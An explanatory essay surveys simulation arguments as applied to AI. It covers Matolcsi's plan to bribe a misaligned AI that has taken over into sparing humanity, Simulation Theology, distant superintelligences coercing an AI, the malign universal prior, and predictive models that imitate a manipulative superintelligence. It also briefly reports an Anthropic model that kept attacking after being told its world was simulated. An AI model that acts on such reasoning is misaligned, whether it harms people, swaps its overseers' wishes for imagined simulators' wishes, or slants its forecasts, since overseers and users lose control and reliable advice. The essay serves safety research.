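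Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares Elga's reasoning to the mistake of a game-show contestant who sticks with his first door after the host has opened another. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, agree with critics that Elga's coin-toss argument for even odds assumes its conclusion, but they still find even odds reasonable when nothing favours either side. They also agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. Surrendering could make sense at much lower odds, since a 10% risk of torture would frighten most people.

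Elga has a different worry about his conclusion. Suppose Dr. Evil already kept 300 brains in vats at his base, all in the same state of mind as him and all to be tortured if they surrender. When the message arrives, he should be 300/302 confident that he is one of those brains, so he should hold out. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil could then make millions. Elga is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race".

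### From the simulation argument to anthropic capture

In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, almost none of those that can run them choose to, or we are almost certainly living in one. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand eventually runs these simulations, and each one that does simulates a million histories like ours. There are then 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, so someone with no other evidence should be 99.9% confident that theirs is simulated.

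An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation might wonder what its simulators want. In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested on a mailing list about future AI that humans could take advantage of this. He imagined a rogue AI that wants only to calculate a certain number to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the Earth into a computer to do it. If things go well for humanity instead, people could later simulate this rogue AI, let it finish its calculation if it spared the simulated humans, and end the simulation if it didn't.

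This can work even if the rogue AI thinks it is unlikely to be in a simulation. Suppose it is certain to finish the calculation if it uses the Earth and 99.9% likely to finish if it doesn't. If the world is real, sparing humans lowers its chance of finishing by a tenth of a percentage point. If the world is Nelson's simulation, it will finish only if it spares them. So it should spare them once it gives the simulation a probability of about 0.1%.

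In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this kind of influence anthropic capture. He remarked that a limit backed by a simulator who doesn't exist might restrain an AI better than a thick steel door.

Nelson thought the idea had a small chance of working but was worth trying. His *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) updates a list of possible failures that he began in 2007. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Its makers, sure that their world was real, might have programmed it to assume the same. It might also have a policy of ignoring anything that looked like coercion. Nelson noted that humans never seem to change what they do after hearing simulation arguments, and he suspected that even Elga wouldn't surrender in Dr. Evil's place. Other minds might respond the same way.

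In another post, Nelson proposed an "Open Promise" that people could make without settling the details. They would promise that if humanity reaches a safe future, it will ask a superintelligent AI which promise would have been best to make beforehand, and then keep that promise. Keeping it must take no more than about 0.001% of the resources humanity has by then, and nobody has to do anything they find blatantly unethical.

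### Matolcsi's proposal

Nelson's calculating AI is unusually easy to satisfy. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible is never finished, and might not count simulated paperclips at all. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, deals with this by paying simulated AIs in the real universe. The plan goes like this:

1. Humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and spreads over a large part of the universe.
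2. It spends a small share of its resources on simulating many civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. These simulations only have to fool an AI that is barely capable of taking over its world. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, the simulators can use real planets under a false sky with fake stars.
3. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to stop anyone from building other dangerous AIs and otherwise leave humans alone. It should also rewrite itself so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
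4. It has to do this before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
5. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe. It can use them as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone.
6. If it harms the humans, or starts investigating whether it is simulated before rewriting itself, they stop it. The best it can then hope for is a server to run on.

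Now suppose that humanity fails and a misaligned AI takes over the real world. It can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it rewrites itself to commit to sparing the humans, then sets out to conquer the universe. The further it gets, the surer it will be that the world is real, because few simulators would bother to simulate whole galaxies. But by then it can't go back on its commitment.

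Today's developers probably can't fool a superintelligence, but Matolcsi's simulators would be far more advanced than the AIs they simulate.

### How confident the AI has to be

Suppose the AI values every planet equally and has credence *q* that it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations. Sparing humans costs it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is simulated. It should spare them if

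10*q* > 1 − *q*,

which means that *q* must be above 1/11, or about 9.1%. The threshold depends on the size of the reward. Matolcsi would pay only 2 planets to an AI that killed most people but left some alive and free, and at that price *q* must be above 1/3. He would pay up to 20 if the AI also improved the Earth in ways that he and its inhabitants approved of. That lowers the threshold to 1/21, ignoring the cost of the improvements.

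The AI may be giving up more than one planet. The fastest way to expand might be to turn the Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make it uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. Allowing for rival aliens that are also expanding, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the reachable universe. Ten planets are negligible by comparison. But he thinks enough people would care about their friends and families to give the AI one part in 10 million, ten times its loss, which would bring the threshold back to 1/11.

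The threshold is much lower for some other goals.

| What the AI wants | Cost of sparing humans if the world is real | Gain if it is simulated | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many planets as possible | 1 planet | 10 planets | 9.1% |
| The same, but sparing humans takes a year | 1 part in 100 million of the reachable universe | 1 part in 10 million | 9.1% |
| More planets, but each doubling is worth about the same | 1 planet out of 10²² | 10 planets instead of none | Below 1 in 10²² |
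| To finish one calculation | 0.1 points of probability | 100 points | 0.1% |
| To survive | 0.1 points of probability | 25 points | 0.4% |
| Something the simulators refuse to provide | 1 planet | Nothing | Never enough |

The row on survival uses Matolcsi's terms for AIs with limited goals. He would ask more of these AIs, which would have to hand over power to a new AI that shares human goals and has instructions to protect the old one. In a simulation, an AI that did this would be certain to survive, one that only spared humans would have a 50% chance, and one that harmed them would have at most a 25% chance.

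Suppose the AI thinks that in the real world it would have a 99% chance of surviving if it took everything, 98.9% if it spared humans, and 95% if it handed over power. It should then spare humans if it thinks the chance that it is being simulated is above 0.4%, and hand over power if it thinks that chance is above about 7%.

An AI's credence that it is simulated should depend on how often civilisations avoid AI takeover. If 1 in 100 civilisations like ours succeeds and runs 1,000 simulations, then for every 99 AIs that take over a real world, 1,000 take over a simulated one, so an AI that has just taken over should be 91% confident that it is simulated. If only one civilisation in a million succeeds, the AI's credence should be about 0.1%, and each simulated AI would need a reward of about 1,000 planets rather than 10. The successful civilisation would then have to give away a total of about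 a million planets. Running more simulations wouldn't reduce that total, because it would have to reward more AIs, even though each would need less.

These sums assume that all the civilisations really exist somewhere. An AI that has just taken over knows that if its world is real, the humans in it have lost, so any human simulators must be somewhere else. If those simulators are merely possible, Elga's principle doesn't apply, and the AI could dismiss them as most people dismiss the idea that they are brains in vats. Matolcsi and his critics mostly discuss this using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches that all exist.

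### Acausal trade

In acausal trade, two parties do things for each other even though they can't communicate or affect each other, because each expects the other to reason in the same way. In this case, humanity gives the AI some planets in the branches where humanity wins, and the AI gives humanity the Earth in the branches where the AI wins. Matolcsi thinks his plan is basically this trade, but finds it easier to think about in terms of simulations.

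The AI's reasons for making the trade differ between the two descriptions. An AI that is sure its world is real would make the trade only if it cares about branches it can't affect and sees its own choice as tied to what people do there. Functional decision theory can recommend the trade in that case, but an AI that follows causal decision theory would refuse. If that AI thinks it may be in a simulation, however, it might comply, because sparing the humans could *cause* it to receive ten planets.

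Matolcsi wants people to actually run a large number of simulations. Several commenters on his essay, including Nate Soares, thought the number of simulations made no difference, because an AI that maximises its expected holdings shouldn't care whether humanity gives 10 planets to each of a million copies or 10 million planets to one. Matolcsi agreed, but he isn't convinced that the first AI to take over will reason this way. An AI that reasons more like a person might be moved by the thought that it is *probably* in a simulation, and spreading the same number of planets over more copies takes few extra resources.

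### Whether success is too rare

Soares criticised weaker versions of the idea in an earlier essay. For instance, he pointed out that humans can't expect an AI to give them half the universe if they would give its simulated copies less than that. Matolcsi asks the AI for one planet and offers ten in return. Soares's main objection to this version is that humans able to keep such an offer may be extremely rare.

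Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of building AI safely may be unsure how hard the problem is. If it is too hard for a civilisation like this one, nearly every branch starting from today will fail, rather than 80% of them. Suppose success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. Only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², would then succeed. Soares reckons that the survivors could give away everything they owned and still struggle to buy one star for each failed branch. He later explained that he chose 75 because it marks this break-even point, not as an estimate of humanity's chances.

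Matolcsi sees no reason to count only branches that split off from today. A civilisation that split off 200 years ago might be much better prepared, and if it was ever unsure of succeeding, it would have had the same reason to make this plan. He also finds the 2⁷⁵ figure hard to reconcile with Soares's choice of career. Quantum chance affects which child a couple conceives, and therefore which researchers are born. If fifty years of such chance can't change humanity's odds by more than 1 in 2⁷⁵, Matolcsi argues, the existence of any one researcher can't either, and Soares would do more good by buying malaria nets.

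Soares replied that he works on AI safety because he doesn't know what will happen, and that this is a good reason even if physics has already determined the outcome. But he agreed that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they began 50 years ago, when they could still change who was born. He doubted they would be enough if they began only a few years before the takeover.

He also described a trade-off. Survivors in branches that split off recently would remember the people who died and want to save them, but there would be hardly any such survivors. There may be more survivors in branches that split off long ago, but they would have an enormous number of failed civilisations to rescue and no special reason to start with this one.

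The trade can run into trouble even at odds far better than 1 in 2⁷⁵. If one branch in a billion succeeds, the survivors can easily give up a planet for each failed branch. But if sparing humans delays every AI by a year, each AI could lose up to one part in 100 million of its universe, and the survivors could need ten times as much as they own to make up for it. Matolcsi admits that the trade becomes difficult at about this point. His plan therefore depends a good deal on whether an AI can expand at full speed while leaving the Earth alone, perhaps by building its factories on Mars.

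### Simulators with other wishes

Soares also doubted that survivors could work out which AIs to reward. One failed branch might have an AI that wants paperclips, and another might have one that wants giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answered that the survivors could simulate how such AIs come about and give each one whatever it turned out to want. AIs that want obelisks would then be about as common among the rewarded AIs as among the AIs that had taken over real worlds.

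While the two were working out the terms of a bet, Soares conceded this point, and granted that the simulators might even wait until some nearby aliens were about to launch a misaligned AI and use that AI as their sample. But he saw no need for deception in that case, because the aliens' neighbours could openly buy the AI's makers from it for the same total price. An AI that expected such buyers would keep copies of the people it killed. Their fate would then depend on the buyers, so Soares expects this kind of future to be weird rather than nice.

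The AI may also think of simulators who want something else. Suppose it gives probability *r* to the world being real, *f* to a simulation that pays 10 planets for sparing humans, and *h* to one that pays 10 planets for getting rid of them. It should spare them if

10*f* > *r* + 10*h*.

With *r* at 50%, *f* at 30% and *h* at 20%, it spares them, because 3 is more than 2.5. If *f* and *h* are both 25%, the two rewards cancel out and it doesn't spare them.

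Matolcsi thinks simulators are more likely to be friendly than not. Our descendants, whether human or AI, have the most obvious interest in this moment of history, and he thinks humans would have at least as much reason as AIs to simulate it. He hopes that an AI will read his essay and take it as evidence that civilisations like ours make such plans. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses AIs directly and argues that they are probably in a simulation with many levels that tests whether they are kind to humans. Such texts are some evidence of what people want now, but they take very little effort to write.

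One commenter objected that an AI that wins could also run a huge number of simulations of its own early days, each using little compute, so that its younger self would feel safe in ignoring humanity's offer. This would be another case of Elga's brain race, and if the AI wins far more often than humanity does, it will also have far more resources for it. Matolcsi replied that the AI would have to outbid humanity as well as run more simulations. An AI that values all planets equally wouldn't give up more than one planet to gain one, while some humans would give up many to save the Earth.

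The commenter expected simulations to make no difference in the end, and thought humanity's share would just reflect its chance of winning, as in ordinary bargaining. Another commenter pointed out that even a tiny share might be enough to keep humans alive, and guessed that one part in 100 million of the AI's expected resources would be sufficient.

An AI could also ignore all its possible simulators because it is too unsure who they are. Matolcsi believes he is probably in a simulation himself, for the same reasons he offers to the AI. He says he sometimes tries to pray, in case someone answers, but hasn't found anything else to do differently. He explains that the simulators in his plan are testing the AI, and it can guess what they want, but he can't guess what his own simulators want from him. Nelson would presumably count him among the humans who hear a simulation argument and carry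 on as before.

### Whether the survivors would pay

Once humanity has survived, carrying out the plan only uses up resources. If you care only about the total amount of good, giving up ten planets to save one is a bad deal. Soares added that one big universe is probably more than twice as good as two small ones, because people can enjoy each other's company.

Matolcsi accepts that total utilitarians would turn the deal down, but says he also just doesn't want his friends and their children to die. A small minority who felt the same way could supply the resources for the plan from their own share. He also thinks that people who warn parents that AI will kill their children should admit it if they wouldn't give up a billionth of the universe to reduce that risk.

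It is unclear whether such a minority will exist. Matolcsi intends to be part of it, and wants to make a commitment now because he expects to care less once he and his friends are safe. A commenter replied that the commitment would carry no weight with a future self who didn't share his present wishes, just as an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend their fortune on action figures. Matolcsi answered that the adult might well keep the vow if it took only one part in 100 million of the fortune. The commenter thought that even this would seem like a lot to future people who could turn every planet into something they valued.

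An AI could still accept the offer if it doubts that the simulators will keep their word. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will, ten planets are worth five to it, and the probability it must assign to being in such a simulation rises from 1/11 to 1/6. If it thinks there is only a 1% chance, the reward is worth a tenth of a planet, and the required probability rises to 91%.

### Offers and threats

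An offer leaves the AI at least as well off as if the simulators had left it alone. A threat makes the AI worse off if it refuses, and usually leaves whoever carries it out somewhat worse off too. The Philosophy Defense Force mixes the two, since it also promises to treat the duplicate well if he surrenders.

The difference between offers and threats matters because a sophisticated AI may have a policy of ignoring threats, as functional decision theory recommends, whereas ignoring offers would only lose it planets it could have gained.

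Matolcsi says his plan isn't a threat, because the simulated AIs wouldn't exist without it and even those that refuse may get a server to live on. Soares thinks this depends on what the AI values. Some AIs might care about their instances' experiences in proportion to the number of instances. Filling the world with copies that do badly unless they obey would then be a way to coerce such an AI, and he expects a sane one to ignore it. They disagree partly about what to compare the refusing AI's fate with, since a server is better than never existing but much worse than keeping the world the AI thought it had won.

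The moral case against threats is that someone may have to carry them out. Dr. Evil's duplicate has existed for only a few minutes and hasn't harmed anyone, yet the Force must be ready to torture him. Matolcsi thinks it is wrong to deliberately bring about what another agent most wants to avoid, even if that agent isn't conscious. Threats may also fail against brave people. In a later discussion of Nelson's idea, one reader said she would accept the torture if she were a copy, because she would know that her side was winning in the real world.

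Offers also have moral problems. The first is that simulating a realistic AI takeover would put the simulated humans through something terrible. Matolcsi would rather fill the simulations with actors from outside or with figures that feel nothing. If that would reveal to the AI that it was in a simulation, he wants the simulated people to have an afterlife good enough to make them glad they existed. He can't avoid the problem for the AI itself, because if the simulators never created an AI with feelings, an AI with feelings would know that it was in the real world.

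Matolcsi's rule that everyone in the simulations must end up glad to exist also creates a loophole. A permanently miserable AI could conclude that nobody who followed it would have created such an AI, and that it is therefore free to kill everyone. Matolcsi would rather accept this risk than break the rule.

Rewarding AIs for showing restraint when they take over might encourage takeovers, so Matolcsi would give at least as much to an AI that could have schemed but chose to let its developers correct its goals. He would also reduce the reward for each person an AI killed while taking over. He doubts that this would help much in an emergency, because the loss of a few planets wouldn't stop an AI from using nuclear weapons on the United States if that made it more likely to win the universe. He wouldn't give planets to an AI that would use them for something atrocious. He would try to find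 a substitute, such as 30 planets with robot foxes for an AI that wanted to hunt real foxes on 10, but some AIs might accept nothing he was willing to give.

### Simulation Theology

In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes training an AI to believe that it is in a simulation, whether or not anyone plans to run one. In the belief system, which he calls Simulation Theology, our universe is a training run meant to develop human minds for work in the real world outside. Its creator sees everything and can step in at any time. If an AI kills, enslaves or pacifies humans, the run becomes useless and the creator may shut it down, destroying the AI too. The AI can't take humanity's place, because the creator has no use for AI minds.

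Habdank got the idea from research on people with psychopathic traits, who he says behave much better if they believe that God is watching and will punish them. He claims only that believing Simulation Theology might make an AI less deceptive, not that the theology is true.

This plan doesn't require anyone to promise the AI anything, so it avoids the question of whether survivors would keep a promise. But it relies mostly on a threat, which an AI that refuses to give in to threats might ignore. It also requires developers to deceive the AI, or at least to teach it something they have no good reason to believe. Habdank concedes that an AI could pretend to believe the doctrine, and that a superintelligence might reject it in favour of a simpler explanation of the world.

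His paper reports no experiments. It proposes first fine-tuning existing models on the doctrine and measuring whether they become more honest. In later stages, researchers would look for the belief inside the model, write it into the principles that developers train models to follow, and finally include it from the start of training.

One reason for caution comes from Anthropic's research model, which never backed off from its attack in the reruns where it was told that everything was simulated. It took "simulated" to mean that nobody would get hurt. Habdank needs an AI to believe both that its world is simulated and that the people in it matter more than anything else there. An AI that learned only the first belief could be more dangerous than one that had never heard of the doctrine.

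## Forecasting systems that suspect a hostile simulator

Matolcsi's simulators want a misaligned AI to spare humanity. A hostile superintelligence could use the same method on an AI that humans had built well. Yudkowsky, in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016), credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with noticing this danger and Nelson with a narrower version of the idea.

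Suppose developers build an AI to do whatever its programmers really want. It never observes the programmers directly, so it infers who probably caused the keystrokes it receives and serves them. Now suppose a superintelligence in another galaxy runs a million copies of this AI and feeds each one the same keystrokes. If the AI believes this and divides its credence evenly between the original and the copies, as Elga recommends, it gives odds of a million to one that its instructions come from the superintelligence. It will then try to please the superintelligence, even though nobody has changed its code.

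The superintelligence can't send the AI a message, so the AI has to work out for itself that it might be a simulated copy. Yudkowsky gives three conditions for this to influence the AI. The AI must reason about what causes its inputs, including the possibility that it is a copy. It must expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to follow something like functional decision theory, so that they would run copies to influence an AI that could foresee this. And its beliefs about its surroundings must be able to redirect its goals. Running the copies would take few resources compared with the region of space the superintelligence stands to gain. The superintelligence would do even better if the AI's expectation of copies were enough, because then it would never have to run them.

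The third condition is the one that designers have most control over.

| The AI's task | What changes if it thinks it is a copy |
|---|---|
| Do what the people typing its instructions want | It serves the simulator, who supplied the keystrokes |
| Learn human values by watching people | It learns from figures that the simulator designed |
| Predict what it will observe next | It predicts what the simulator will show it |
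| Stop when a stop signal arrives | Nothing, because the signal arrives either way |

Developers could tell the second AI to assume that the people it watches are real. But they would need a precise rule for which hypotheses about its world to exclude, and it is unclear how to write one.

### A forecaster that advises a government

The third AI in the table may be less safe than it looks. It doesn't try to change anything, but people act on its forecasts. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) imagines a superintelligent forecaster that always gives its honest best estimate of what it will observe. Humanity is in a territorial dispute with aliens and asks the forecaster how likely it is that, in ten years, the president will approve of how humanity handled the crisis if it goes to war, and how likely if it gives in.

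By ordinary reasoning, humanity would win a war against the aliens and the president would be pleased. But the forecaster infers that a civilisation could easily simulate a forecaster at such a moment without simulating the humans around it, so there may be many more copies than originals. The most likely reason to run the copies is to influence the original. The forecaster then estimates what such simulators want, and concludes that the aliens' values are more common in the universe than humanity's. If it is a copy, the simulators will probably show it a pleased president after surrender and an unhappy one after war. So it forecasts that surrender will go well, and humanity surrenders.

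Suppose there are 1,000 simulated copies of each real forecaster. In the real world, the president would approve of war with probability 90% and of surrender with probability 20%. In the simulations, those probabilities are 0% and 100%.

| | Every instance counts equally | Instances count by what is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| President approves of war | 0.09% | 90% |
| President approves of surrender | 99.9% | 20% |

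The second column assumes that a decision in the real world matters a million times as much as one in a simulation. Matolcsi thinks this is closer to what the humans needed to know, because whole regions of space depend on the real decision and very little depends on a simulated one. The humans went wrong by asking for a probability. Their evidence also differed from the forecaster's. A farmer on the border can tell that he exists, which counts against a simulation containing only the forecaster, but the forecaster has only the farmer's claim that he exists.

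Developers would have difficulty weighting forecasts by their stakes. They could score an ordinary forecast by waiting to see what happens, but they would have no record of how much a decision mattered across all the worlds in which someone might have faced it.

### The universal prior

Matolcsi presents his story as a simpler form of Christiano's argument about an ideal method of prediction. This method comes from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher who wanted a general rule for continuing any sequence of bits. Most people, for example, would continue 011011011011011 with a 0. Solomonoff's rule predicts the next bit using every program that could have produced the sequence, giving more weight to shorter ones.

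A prior is an assignment of probabilities before any evidence comes in. The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, gives a sequence *x* the probability that a universal computer (one that can run any program) will produce output beginning with *x* if someone feeds it a random program, as *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) explains. If coin tosses choose each bit of the program, a particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. So, leaving technicalities aside,

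*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all programs whose output begins with *x*, where *n* is each program's length.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The forecaster discards programs whose output conflicts with past observations, then averages the remaining programs' predictions for the next bit in proportion to their weights.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that forecasts based on the universal prior become accurate with enough observations if a computable process generates the data. But no computer can calculate this prior exactly. The prior also depends on the choice of universal computer, since a program may be short in one language and long in another. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), forecasts based on different choices converge as data accumulate.

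### A civilisation inside a short program

Christiano claims that the universal prior is "malign", because some of the short programs contain agents who would distort its forecasts for their own ends. Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020):

1. A short program can contain simple laws of physics and a starting state, and run for an enormous time. The universal prior penalises a program's length but not its running time.
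2. In some of the universes that such programs simulate, intelligent life evolves and spreads.
3. The program must also say which part of its universe to read out as its output, such as the state of one particular spot at regular intervals.
4. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They realise that their universe is therefore one that the universal prior takes seriously, and that people in other universes may use that prior to make decisions.
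5. They simulate those people, work out which spots a short program would be likely to read, and make those spots display the data that the people are observing. Their program now predicts well, so it keeps its weight.
6. When the people face an important decision, the inhabitants display whatever forecast would lead to the outcome they want.

Humans could attempt this too. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, from 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if a cubic metre of iron is at a certain place on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. By moving the iron in and out, we could make the program output any sequence of 1s and 0s we liked.

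The shortest way to predict a power station's output, say, could involve simulating an alien civilisation, absurd as that seems. Simulating a simple universe whose inhabitants simulate ours might take fewer bits than describing ours directly. Xu compares this to a programming language that works like Python except that programmers must type every character ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add a command to run it.

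A program that predicts honestly for years and then cheats isn't necessarily longer than one that only predicts honestly, because it doesn't need extra instructions for when to cheat. It contains only the physics of a simulated world, the starting state and where in that world to read the predictions, and the inhabitants work out when to cheat.

### Two programs that agree about the past

Suppose a city's predictor has received 10,000 daily readings from the power grid, and only two programs fit all of them. Program A simulates the grid and its surroundings. Program B simulates a distant civilisation that has been reproducing the readings. The city is considering letting a new AI run the grid, and asks the predictor whether there will be a major blackout within a year if it does. Program A correctly outputs "yes", but Program B outputs "no" because the civilisation's inhabitants want that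 AI in charge.

If A is *a* bits long and B is *b* bits long, their weights were 2⁻ᵃ and 2⁻ᵇ at the start. Both predicted every reading correctly, so the readings haven't changed the ratio. The forecast probability of a blackout is

2⁻ᵃ / (2⁻ᵃ + 2⁻ᵇ).

| Length of B compared with A | Forecast probability of a blackout |
|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | 99.9% |
| 3 bits longer | 89% |
| The same | 50% |
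| 3 bits shorter | 11% |
| 10 bits shorter | 0.1% |

Another 10,000 ordinary readings wouldn't help, because B would predict those correctly too. The blackout would reduce B's weight to zero, but by then the AI would already be running the grid.

This is compatible with the proof that the forecasts become accurate. The proof shows that the predictor's total error over all time, in bits, is at most roughly the length of A. Giving the truth a probability of one in nine, as in the fourth row, is an error of about 3.2 bits (log₂ 9). If A is 1,000 bits long, the predictor could make about 300 errors of that size, all of them on questions that matter.

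### Which program is shorter

To estimate the length of a program like B, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules and can form very complicated patterns. Programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu starts with 6 bytes, adds 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for where to read the output, and gets about 16. He then widens the estimate to between 10 and 1,000 bytes. He guesses that the universal prior will have taken in at least a million bytes of observations by the time someone uses it for an important decision, so the civilisation would add very little to the program's length.

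Nobody knows whether 8 bytes could be enough to start intelligent life. B also has to be short compared with A, not just compared with a million bytes, because an honest program can begin with simple physics too.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, compares the lengths of the honest program and the simulators' program. The honest program has to specify our physics and then locate one sensor among all the stars, dust clouds and planets, which takes a lot of bits. The simulators' program has to specify their own physics and then pick out one of their simulations. But the simulators simulate only beings who make important decisions, so their program doesn't need extra bits to rule out the dust clouds. Wyeth used to think Christiano's argument was wrong. He now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw, and he can't say which program is shorter.

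Xu thinks the simulators also gain an advantage by being selective. They can ignore users whose version of the universal prior gives the simulators little weight, and concentrate on the rest, perhaps one in a million or one in a billion. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, which he estimates are 999 out of every 1,000. Together, these choices help the simulators as much as shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits. In the power grid example, 10 bits were enough to reverse the forecast.

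But the inhabitants of a program can't see its output. If we moved iron around on the Moon, we would never know whether a program was reading that spot, another spot, or nothing. Xu answers that a civilisation could use many likely spots at once, concentrating on those it could control without much sacrifice. It would still be spending resources on an attempt whose results it could never check. It would also have to simulate other universes in enough detail to foresee their decisions, although it could spread that effort over many of them.

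Rival simulators might also cancel each other out. Xu replies that a few of the simplest universes may hold most of the weight, and few of them will care about any particular decision. If 100 equally influential civilisations did want different things, each could act with 1% probability and leave the remaining cases to the others. This assumes that they can coordinate without communicating.

Wyeth thinks these demands together weaken the case for hostile simulators. The simulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, and that life must have plenty of computing power and care a great deal about other universes. Every important decision that passes without interference is further evidence against such simulators. Wei Dai objects that they could keep starting new simulations from the latest point in real history, and each would look just like a world where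 nobody had interfered yet. Wyeth replies that a predictor would eventually learn that it wasn't in such a simulation, though this might take many years. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

### Asking a language model about the future

Nobody can run the universal prior, but people do ask language models for forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) treats a language model as if it were predicting what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet. A prompt then works like an observation. The model infers what kind of world would contain that text and predicts what comes next there.

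A user could therefore ask for documents that nobody has written yet. An earlier essay, *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), suggests describing a world that banned research into more powerful AI in 2000, devoted 2% of its income to AI alignment, and in the year 4000 published a textbook with the solution. The model would then write the textbook.

The trouble is that the likeliest author of a very impressive document may be an AI. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 it would probably have been the work of two great human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer's. Now suppose a user asks for a full solution to AI alignment dated one year from now. The model gives humans a 1 in 10,000 chance of publishing one by then. It thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned superintelligence will exist by then and publish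 a fake one to manipulate its readers. Both are unlikely, but the prompt implies that one of them happened, so the probability that the document is a fake is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 91%.

The model will then probably write its best guess at what the superintelligence would have written, and the user will read it as research.

The superintelligence never has to exist, as long as the model considers it likely enough. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would be unwise to trust even a human researcher who was trying hard to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. A future AI also wouldn't have to simulate anyone to have much the same influence as Christiano's simulators. It would only have to publish something that would mislead people who saw a prediction of it.

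Asking about the present instead doesn't remove the danger, because a complete solution appearing today would be so surprising that the model might infer that a hidden superintelligence had already produced it. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that asking for predictions of the future is fairly safe if misaligned AI is unlikely, but people need those predictions more when it is likely, which is when they are dangerous. The researchers would rather have the model predict humans doing difficult work in a world without advanced AI.

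A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* doubted that it was safe to ask about such worlds. Citing the argument about the universal prior, the commenter suggested that the more improbable the world in the prompt, the more likely it might be that a deceptive AI had secretly taken it over and was staging events there in order to get simulated. Another reader replied that a language model's predictions come from its training data, and saw no reason for it to favour worlds with short descriptions.

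Hubinger and colleagues want a model to keep treating its "camera", the source of the data it predicts, as one particular physical process on Earth. This should also give some protection against simulators, because a model that predicted any data stream matching its inputs would have to account for the streams that simulators feed to copies of it.

### The evidence from trained systems

The case that a trained system might change a forecast because it suspects a hostile simulator is entirely theoretical. Neither Hubinger and colleagues nor the work on the universal prior reports an experiment in which this happened.

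Some anecdotal evidence supports the related worry about predicting AI authors. Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, write an article on the future of AI, and the article ended with a statement that an AI had written it. They took this as a sign that the model had come to expect an AI author, but noted that its later training might have biased it toward describing itself as an AI. When they tried the same prompt again some time afterwards, they got a different text.

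GPT-3.5 also didn't seem to be predicting the future when asked to. It used "today" to mean the actual present, not the date in the prompt. The version that wrote the article on AI often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. A model like this would answer a question about 2050 by writing what someone today might pass off as a document from 2050. That makes it less exposed to future AIs, but also less useful. These models are now several generations old.

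Anthropic's models acted on a belief that their surroundings were simulated, but they took the simulation for an ordinary cybersecurity exercise and weren't making forecasts. A first experiment could give a current model pairs of forecasting questions, one with an essay about distant simulators in the prompt and one without. If the essay changed the forecasts, that would show that the argument can influence a model that has just read it, but not that a model would come up with the idea unprompted, as Yudkowsky's first condition requires.

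### What limited computation rules out

Simulating a universe until it produces a civilisation takes vastly more computation than any real learner has. The speed prior, a proposed replacement for the universal prior, penalises slow programs by roughly one bit for each doubling of their running time. A program that needed 10⁶⁰ steps to reach its first forecast would incur a penalty of about 200 bits, far more than the 30 to 40 bits that simulators might gain by choosing their targets.

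But an honest program that simulated our own universe from the beginning would receive a similar penalty. A commenter on Wyeth's post made this point about a stricter rule, which excludes every program that runs longer than some limit. That rule excludes programs that simulate the real universe as well as those that simulate the simulators' universe, leaving whatever quick method happens to forecast well. That method might have its own bias toward simple explanations, or even its own goals. Another commenter defended the rule because it still limits the predictor's total error, but as in the power-grid example, a limit on total error doesn't prevent a few badly timed errors.

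A quick method could also reason about simulators without simulating them in detail, as the forecaster in Matolcsi's story does. A review posted below *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that the danger therefore extends beyond the universal prior. On this view, an AI is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses about its own observations as well as the world, and can reason well enough to estimate what kinds of civilisation exist. Such an AI would try to explain why it is *this* observer, at the centre of an important decision, and "somebody is simulating this observer" is a simple explanation.

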